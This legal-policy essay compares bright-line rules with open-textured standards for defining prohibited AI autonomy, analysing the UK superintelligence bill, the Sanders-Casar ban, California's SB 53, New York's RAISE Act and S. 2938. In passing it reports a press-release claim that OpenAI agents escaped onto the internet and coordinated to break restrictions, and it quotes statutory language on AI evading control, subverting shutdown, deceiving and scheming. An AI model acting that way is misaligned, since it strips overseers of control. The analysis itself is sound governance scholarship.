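# Bright-line rules and open-textured standards for defining prohibited AI autonomy

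## What rules and standards are, and what a limit on AI autonomy has to define

A law against artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act too independently of people has to define how much independence is too much, and lawmakers can do this with a bright-line rule or an open-textured standard. A bright-line rule is one whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, often with a number, so that applying it takes little judgement. An example would be a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An open-textured standard uses general words, such as "meaningful" or "reasonable", and a court or regulator largely settles what they require when applying them to a case. A ban on systems that run with "no meaningful human oversight" would be a standard of this kind.

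The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and to take actions such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. AI autonomy is the degree to which such a system chooses and carries out steps without a person directing or approving them.

### Content before the act and content after it

Under a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, anyone who drives faster than 55 has broken the law, whatever the road conditions. Under a law that tells people to "drive reasonably", a court has to consider the rain, traffic and visibility to decide how fast was too fast. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses nearly the same pair of examples to distinguish rules from standards. In his account, a rule ties a definite legal result to facts that the lawmaker names in advance, while a standard has the adjudicator apply a background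 principle to whatever facts turn out to be relevant.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules from standards solely by whether their content is set before the regulated conduct (ex ante), as with rules, or after it (ex post), as with standards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Kaplow adds that if everyone knows the court will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard already works almost like a rule, whatever its wording. A phrase like "dangerous level of autonomy" could also come to work like a rule once a regulator published a test and everyone expected the courts to follow it.

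Most laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard, and court decisions can move them toward either one. A speed limit becomes slightly more like a standard each time a judge excuses a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. Korobkin argues that if judges grant such excuses often and unpredictably, the limit has become a standard, even though it still specifies a number. A landlord's duty to provide "habitable" flats is a standard, but it becomes more like a rule once a court has held that a flat without heating is not habitable and later courts treat that holding as binding. Tests that list the relevant factors but give them no weights fall in the middle, because people know what a court will consider but often not what it will conclude.

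Rules and standards can each be simple or detailed. A rule can set a speed limit of 55 everywhere or vary the limit by road, vehicle, hour and weather, and a standard's complexity depends on how much the adjudicator considers. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which analyzes the costs of each form, separates a law's level of detail from the question of when its content is determined. Kaplow points out that a tax code draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay, although people tend to assume that standards are subtler than rules. A bright-line limit on AI autonomy can therefore set different thresholds for different circumstances, and a standard requiring "meaningful oversight" may still be applied without careful inquiry.

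Rules do fail, though, either by missing harmful cases (under-inclusion) or by catching harmless ones (over-inclusion). Korobkin illustrates under-inclusion with a night-time noise limit of 100 decibels. A reveller could comply while playing a stereo at 99 decibels by an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, and the limit may even encourage other revellers to turn their music up to 99. A rule that every manufacturer must fit a certain safety device is over-inclusive because it binds even manufacturers whose designs make the device pointless.

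Rules can be over- or under-inclusive because they use a measurable proxy for the danger the law is meant to prevent. A noise rule might use decibels as a proxy for disturbance, and a compute cap would use compute as a proxy for danger. The cap might cover an enormous model that only forecasts the weather and miss a small one that somebody has connected to a bank account and left running. Standards can avoid this problem in theory, but Korobkin notes that adjudicators make mistakes, save effort or pursue their own agendas, so standards can also be over- or under-inclusive in practice.

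### Open texture and the park

A better definition can only partly fix these misfires, because concepts have what philosophers call "open texture". In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert traces the term to Friedrich Waismann (1896–1959), an Austrian mathematician and philosopher of the Vienna Circle, who introduced it in a 1945 paper on verifiability. His original German phrase translates as "porosity of concepts".

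*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains Waismann's idea that a word has open texture if a case could arise in which neither its established use nor any other fact settles whether it applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat next door and then seeing it grow to a gigantic size or revive after death. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether the animal is still one. He tried the same with gold, which seems to have an exact definition, by imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation.

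Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that by agreeing on a height, such as the 1.835 metres Shapiro and Roberts offer. Open texture can't be fixed this way because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts also take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn that is closer to technology law. The word "mother" was clear enough until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and another to raise it. People had ordinarily used the word on the assumption that one woman did all three. When people speak of "human approval", they similarly assume that the person approving has read the request, understands it, and is agreeing to one act rather than to hundreds, and AI agents can make each of these assumptions false.

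Lawyers know the idea from an example by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, supposes a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which deduction cannot settle, so somebody has to take responsibility for a decision. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly drew the example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a federal statute on stolen vehicles.

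In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart went further and argued that lawmakers should not want a rule that settles everything. Their aims are incomplete because they cannot foresee every case. A council that banned vehicles to preserve quiet never decided whether to give up some of that quiet so a child could drive an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. If the council fixes the definition of "vehicle" anyway, it settles such cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

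This is partly an argument for standards, but Hart held that every legal system needs firm rules as well. He thought they work where a feature of the conduct matters so much that hardly any circumstance would change people's view of it. Killing is an example, so the law can forbid it, with a few exceptions, instead of relying on a variable standard such as "due respect for human life". He thought firm rules also work where a feature matters by convention. For example, it is unimportant which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all know which it is. Much of the argument over AI bans depends on whether autonomy has a feature of either kind.

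The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even in Hart's core cases, nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. He gave the example of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In another example, a station bans sleeping to stop people living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. Schauer thinks Fuller was wrong about language, because words carry meaning of their own, but that he found a real problem, because their plain meaning sometimes gives a foolish result. The truck is a troubling example only because a truck is a vehicle, and nobody would worry about a memorial bed of poppies.

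Someone drafting a ban on AI autonomy should expect disputes over borderline cases, such as whether a weekly review of the logs counts as oversight. They should also expect the wording to clearly cover some harmless cases that nobody meant to forbid. A numerical threshold helps with the first problem but not the second, and even a compute cap leaves room for dispute over what counts as "training".

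### Why autonomy resists definition

Hart's "vehicle" had a clear core case, the motor car, but it is less clear what the core case of autonomy would be. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, report that "agent" still lacks a standard definition and that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. A program that works through a fixed script overnight, unattended, arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

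Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places agents on a sliding scale, where a higher level means less user input and less developer-written code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, find no standardised way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and propose adapting the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's capabilities separately from what its owner allows it to do, and accepts that organisations may want a different number of levels. These scales measure different things, so a legislature that banned "level 5" agents would have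 to specify which scale it meant.

Autonomy depends on more than the model. Feng and colleagues show this by varying an agent's design while keeping the same model, tools, computer and request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent stays in the background, suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. When the user is a collaborator, the two share out the tasks, and the user can take over at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent runs the project and comes back for advice, and the user may be able only to pause the work and ask for changes, not to take direct control. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four parts that together shape an agent's behaviour: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it (the "harness"), its tools, and the environment where it runs. Someone other than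 the developer may control several of these.

Autonomy and danger also do not always go together. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and almost no power to affect anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that this also happens in practice. The company had its own model, Claude, score nearly a million actions by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates about one company's traffic, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Still, they suggest that autonomy is not dangerous in itself, in the way that killing is harmful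 in itself. A ban based only on high autonomy would be over-inclusive.

Autonomy changes after a model is released. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably explain part of it. So if a regulator tests a model's autonomy on release day, users may change it within months.

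Counting approvals does not solve this. The experienced users who approved less also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. It also acknowledges that users who face dozens of approval requests sometimes stop paying attention to them. The result is nominal approval, a human sign-off that does not affect what the system does. It seems possible for approvals to increase while supervision gets worse, although interruptions don't prove good supervision either.

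### What a limit could attach to

A drafter has to choose something for the limit to attach to, and there are five main candidates.

- Training inputs: the law could forbid training a model with more than a stated amount of compute, whatever the model goes on to do.
- Time or actions without approval: it could cap the minutes an agent may run, or the steps it may take, before a person signs off.
- Capability: it could forbid systems that can complete certain tasks alone in a test, even if nobody ever lets them do so in practice.
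- Actual conduct: it could forbid particular acts, such as moving money, when a system performs them without a human decision.
- Quality of supervision: it could require that the person in charge has the information, the time and the power to stop the system.

A limit on how hard a task an AI can complete and a limit on how long it can run would put the line in very different places. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic measured Claude Code's turns at the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes. It warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures task difficulty and its own measures running time. A drafter could easily confuse the two, and a five-hour limit on capability would forbid quite different systems from a five-hour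 limit on running time.

Compute and minutes are easy to express as numbers, while the quality of supervision is hard to quantify. Capability and conduct could be defined with either numbers or words. Autonomy comes in degrees, depends on the people and tools around a model, and changes after release. Should a ban on it define the boundary with a number, a phrase or both?

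## How current laws and bills word the limit

Most laws and bills so far use a number to set which models or companies they cover, and general words to describe the ability or behaviour that worries their drafters. California and New York have enacted laws of this kind. Neither state bans autonomous AI, but both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The two texts that would ban systems outright are still bills, one in the UK Parliament and one in the US Congress, and both define the permanent ban in words, without a number. Another bill in Congress, S. 2938, would set up federal testing of the largest models.

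Both bans target artificial superintelligence (ASI), hypothetical AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system would not necessarily be autonomous, since it could still wait for instructions. But the UK bill specifies in detail when an AI system counts as acting without a human, and the US bill's sponsors present it as a ban on machines that people cannot control.

### The UK bill

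Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill is a private member's bill, brought by an individual MP rather than the government, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence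 ban, No 10 says no*.

ControlAI's campaign draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* predates the bill's introduction in Parliament. Its central definition matches the one Pinsent Masons later quoted, except that the draft has "capabilities" where the law firm has "capability". Other clauses may have changed more.

Clause 3 defines the banned system, an "ASI system", as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Only this closed list works like a rule, while "serious damage" and "circumvent" are standards. The clause does not mention autonomy, so it could arguably cover a program that criminals direct at every step, if the program helped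 them evade the police on a large enough scale. Sobel had earlier argued for a different definition, in an amendment that would have required an AI "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that definition as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability.

Autonomy comes back in the parts of the bill about "precursors", which are steps on the way to superintelligence. Clause 5 names four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An AI system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", and clause 5(4) describes three situations in which human involvement is too slight to prevent that:

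- The person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". An employee who clicks "approve" on forty requests without reading them would be an example.
- The person only supplies resources or access, or carries out what the system directs. Someone who rents servers and types in passwords because an agent asked for them would fall here. This is the closest of the three to a rule, because a court can usually find out who was giving the instructions.
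- The involvement is otherwise too little to amount to "meaningful human direction or control" over the material steps. This is a pure standard. Suppose a person picks the target, chooses between two plans and then leaves the agent to carry one out. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether that is meaningful direction.

The test in clause 5(4) is what a system could do with little human involvement, not how anyone actually runs it. A developer whose engineers carefully supervise every action may therefore still have built a system with a precursor skill.

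Clause 6 requires ministers to list "automated AI research and development" as a precursor "accelerant", and defines this as the aim of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Under clause 6(3), a system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

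Clause 6(3) lacks the "nominal or perfunctory" wording of clause 5(4). If an agent proposes new training methods overnight and a manager approves them each morning in ten seconds, a court applying clause 5(4) would have to consider whether the manager's involvement was nominal. Under clause 6(3), the system arguably has no material autonomy, however little the manager read, because the manager approved the methods before the next stage began. A prosecutor could reply that "approved" implies a real decision. Defence lawyers would answer that the drafters excluded perfunctory involvement in one clause and not in the next, presumably on purpose. On its face, then, clause 6(3) works more like a rule, because a court can check compliance against a log of sign-offs, though this also lets a developer comply with nominal approval. The clause still leaves open what a "material stage" is, which might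 be a whole project or a single experiment.

The bill's heaviest penalties depend on these definitions. Clause 7 makes it a crime to work intentionally on developing an ASI system, or to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing one. It also covers facilitating such development, which includes anything designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Someone charged with intentional development cannot use as a defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was secondary to other research. Clause 14 makes it a separate crime to engage intentionally in activities that count as a precursor accelerant.

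An individual convicted under clause 7 faces up to life imprisonment under clause 17. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must also order forfeiture of the models, data and hardware involved. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to offences under clause 14. A manager's quick sign-off could therefore determine whether automated AI research is punishable by up to life imprisonment.

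Under clause 13, an improvement is a "material improvement" if a qualified evaluator would consider it a "meaningful increase", which replaces one open word with another. That definition applies only "for the purposes of this section", so the same phrase in clause 7 is undefined. Clause 8 helps prosecutors by judging recklessness against what a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done. It also adds a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from a stated fact unless the other side disproves it. If a developer broke the precautions that ministers prescribed, and the breach was materially connected with the risk, this establishes recklessness in the absence of contrary evidence.

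The bill relies little on numbers. Ministers must list compute as a precursor resource, and the suppliers they designate must then record who receives it and how much, but the bill does not cap compute. Ministers may also set test thresholds for precursor skills, which courts would treat as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement.

The draft also contains some wrong cross-references. Clause 6(3) defines material autonomy for the research "to which subsection (3) relates", so it refers to itself, though it evidently means subsection (2). Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under clause 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections. Clause 20 cites clause 13(7) for an offence that is in clause 13(9). Parliament could fix these errors easily, and a court could probably work out what the drafters meant. But in a criminal statute, a defendant would have good reason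 to argue that clause 14 has no penalty until Parliament corrects clause 18.

Sobel defended the bill as a way to "compel the government to reckon with" the threat, and he wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. That helps explain the broad wording, since a bill meant mainly to start a debate doesn't need to settle every borderline case. If it passed, prosecutors and juries would have to settle those cases.

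### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

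*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their bill's announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to strip humanity of power, for example by toppling or "undermining" the US government. Both definitions are standards. The first doesn't specify whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert, or list which domains count. In the second, "undermining" might mean anything from a coup to an effective disinformation campaign.

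The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first test before they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only equals people would no longer qualify, and "most" is harder to satisfy than "a broad range".

Neither test depends on human oversight, so the ban would cover a sufficiently capable system under constant human supervision but not a mediocre agent left running alone for a month. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar also pointed to a further ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Self-modification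 is closer to autonomy, but Stan reported that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats it as a warning sign to monitor, a much lighter consequence than a ban.

The bill does use a number in its temporary pause, which would immediately halt work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause would start under a bright-line rule, but the condition for ending it is closer to a standard, because somebody would have to judge whether the department's rules were clear. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public.

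Individuals who violate or try to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. A separate constitutional doctrine determines whether wording this open is too vague to define a crime.

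Critics disagree about what is wrong with the bill. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to the wording, arguing that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' publicity gives this objection some support. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office described the bill as banning systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The same press release reported that over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. If abilities like these are enough for a ban, the bill might cover some systems that companies have already built. The objection is weaker against the test that a system must outperform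 people in most domains, although a defendant could still ask who decides whether a system does so.

Other critics object to the ban's reach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports creating an AI agency. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar says some people in the tech industry also oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

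Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He added that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. In these replies he addressed the complaints about the bill's reach but did not explain how a court would tell a banned system from a permitted one. The bill would also direct the new department to pursue international agreements alongside the State Department. Cappelletti quoted supporters of the ban inside the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

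### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds are rules, and a company can usually tell from its own records whether it crosses them.

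The phrase about oversight appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or engaging, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

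The definition therefore uses numerical thresholds for the size of the harm and a standard for the absence of a human, and the law does not define "meaningful". This standard concerns actual conduct, unlike the capability test in clause 5(4) of the UK bill. If an agent empties thousands of bank accounts while a contractor approves its requests with little attention, someone has to decide whether that was meaningful supervision.

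That decision matters much less in California than it would under the UK bill, because SB 53 doesn't forbid a model from acting without oversight. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company can therefore turn the standard into a rule for itself. If its framework promises that a person will review every payment an agent makes above $1,000, the state can hold the company to that figure.

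New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version forbade developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". A model could cause critical harm by acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the deployment ban and brought the definitions close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

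New York nearly enacted a prohibition that depended on the phrase "no meaningful human intervention", but settled for disclosure instead. It's unclear how much the phrase's vagueness contributed to this, since developers had other reasons to oppose a deployment ban and Hochul wanted a law similar to California's.

### Federal testing under S. 2938

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would use a compute threshold to decide which models the government examines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor and a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

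The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to the summary at Congress Docket. The bill describes the dangers to look for in general terms. An "adverse AI incident" includes a loss-of-control scenario, a threat to critical infrastructure, a "significant erosion" of civil liberties or markets, and scheming behaviour by an AI system. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, so it is closer to a limit on autonomy than either part of the Sanders and Casar definition.

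S. 2938 would set up a programme to evaluate AI systems, but it would not ban superintelligence. The programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or "exceed human oversight or operational control", according to the bill text at congress.wiki. Officials would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, and the Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework for federal oversight. Testers and legislators would use the bill's standards long before any court had to apply them to a defendant. A framework from Senator Blackburn's office includes a similar programme in the Department of Energy.

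### The texts compared

| Text and status | Trigger words | Rule or standard | Who decides | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK bill, clauses 3 and 7 (bill; ban) | Can seriously damage UK security by its capabilities to "neutralise" or "circumvent" authorities | Standard | Criminal courts | Up to life in prison; companies, up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater |
| UK bill, clause 5(4) (bill; part of the clause 7 offence) | Human involvement "nominal or perfunctory" or not "meaningful" | Standard | Ministers list the skills; courts apply the test | As above |
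| UK bill, clauses 6(3) and 14 (bill; ban) | "Material autonomy": no prior human approval of each material stage | Mostly a rule, with an open "material stage" | Ministers list the accelerants; courts apply the test | As above, if clause 18 is corrected |
| Sanders and Casar bill (bill; permanent ban) | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could disempower humanity | Standard | New AI department and courts | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
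| Sanders and Casar bill (bill; temporary pause) | 10^25 training operations | Rule | New AI department and courts | As above |
| SB 53, California (law; disclosure and reporting) | Over 10^26 operations; "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Rule for coverage, standard for the risk | Developer first, then Attorney General and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (law, as amended; disclosure and reporting) | Close to California's | Rule for coverage, standard for the risk | Developer first, then state officials and courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
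| S. 2938 (bill; federal testing) | Over 10^26 operations; "adverse AI incident" | Rule for coverage, standard for the risk | Department of Energy and Congress | At least $1 million a day |

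## The case for numerical limits

Of the laws and bills compared above, only the temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill uses a number to define what developers may not do. Supporters of numerical limits think a permanent ban should use one too. Part of their case predates AI and concerns the judges, police officers and regulators who apply the law.

### Rules as a check on officials

Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave a well-known defence of firm rules in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). He was writing about judge-made law, but most of his argument also applies to statutes. A judge who announces a general rule binds lower courts and himself, because he will have to follow it in later cases where he dislikes the result. If he holds only that someone broke the law "on balance", he can hold the opposite next time, and critics will struggle to show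 that the two decisions conflict. Similarly, a regulator who found one company's oversight "meaningful" and a rival's inadequate could always point to some difference between them. Under a legal limit of 10^24 operations, the regulator would have to miscount the operations to favour one company.

Scalia also thought that people must be able to find out what the law requires. He recalled the story that the emperor Nero posted his edicts high on columns, where they were harder to read and so easier to break. An AI company can estimate a training run's compute before it rents the chips, but it has no similar way to predict how a jury will interpret the word "meaningful".

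Scalia accepted that every rule fits a few cases poorly. He also left room for discretion where lawmakers cannot write an exact rule, and an opponent of numerical limits could say that autonomy is such a case. Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, add that the US Constitution relies on standards much more than Scalia's approach suggests.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer puts less weight on planning. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he calls predictability an "often overstated" virtue and gives two other reasons for having rules. One is that officials make mistakes. He imagines a police officer who wants to bug a dangerous suspect without the required court order. The officer may be right that this suspect should be an exception. But if every officer could make that judgement, some would get it wrong, and their errors might do more harm than the rule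 does.

Schauer's other reason is that rules settle who decides. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators, and Congress may not raise it to thirty-five even if that would be wiser. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer 1991) develops this into a general account of rules as devices for allocating power.

A compute cap would give the legislature the power to decide how much risk to accept, and a developer could not escape that decision by persuading an inspector that its model was a harmless exception. Under a ban on systems without "meaningful" oversight, the developer would first judge whether its oversight was meaningful, and an official who knew less about the model would have to overturn that judgement. Schauer doesn't think rules are always better, because the comparison depends on how good the officials are. His argument for rules is therefore strongest where regulators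 know much less than the companies they regulate.

Firm rules can be harsh. Schauer cites *United States v. Locke*, in which the Supreme Court enforced an obviously misdrafted requirement to file before 31 December against people who had filed on that day. A limit of 10^24 operations could be enforced just as strictly against a developer whose training run used 1.01 × 10^24.

### Hernández on AI bans

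Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, applied the case for precision to AI in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). She criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, some of which define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández argues that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that if only the catastrophe can prove a system was illegal, nobody will be left to enforce the ban. She would ban the steps that make a catastrophe possible. She points out that under US export-control law, supplying restricted software without a licence is already an offence, whatever the supplier intended.

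This objection applies less to the British and American bills than to the proposals she had in mind. Both depend on what a system could do, which a court could in principle determine before anything went wrong. But the evidence would be hard to get. A prosecutor might have to prove that a system could neutralise the armed forces when it had never tried to, and the defence could call experts who doubted it.

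Hernández also expects that if an AGI ban is vaguely worded, companies' own lawyers will identify the grey areas and find ways to comply on paper. Multinationals avoid tax right up to the line of illegal evasion, with audited books to prove that they complied, and she guesses that they get away with about 80% of what they attempt. She accepts that vague terms work in ordinary law, because society can withstand that much tax avoidance, or a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. She doesn't think it could withstand an AGI ban that companies had "80% avoided".

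The tax example doesn't fit her conclusion very well. Tax codes are full of exact rules, and companies can go right up to a line only if they know where it is. A reader in Tokyo replied that Japan's tax authority deters this behaviour by keeping its lines ambiguous.

Hernández wants precise thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, deceive people systematically or acquire resources at scale. In the version she posted on LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, she calls these examples "merely illustrative" and attaches no numbers to them. She doesn't argue for a compute cap either. She fears that policymakers will choose compute because it is easy to measure, and that the whole industry will then optimise against the number, like Korobkin's reveller who turns his stereo up to 99 decibels. But she told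 a LessWrong reader that a hard limit on chips, though imperfect, is "at least tractable".

To turn "can copy itself" into a bright line, a drafter would have to specify the computers in the test, the tools the system gets, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as a pass. One proposal would ban any model that its makers expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This threshold is precise, but an exam score is poor evidence of whether a system can act alone.

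### What the nuclear numbers do

Hernández uses nuclear arms control as her model for a good ban. She lists four thresholds: zero yield for nuclear tests, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures are real, but most of them do not define what is banned.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, counting only the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors use these quantities to plan how small a loss they must be able to detect. The quantities do not limit how much a country may own. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, legally holds tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection.

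The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding among exporting countries. Its members agree to a strong presumption against exporting missiles above that size, but the regime doesn't forbid anyone to build them. Zero yield is the closest of the four to a ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion, but it has not come into force. Its text contains no figure, but governments interpret it to mean zero yield.

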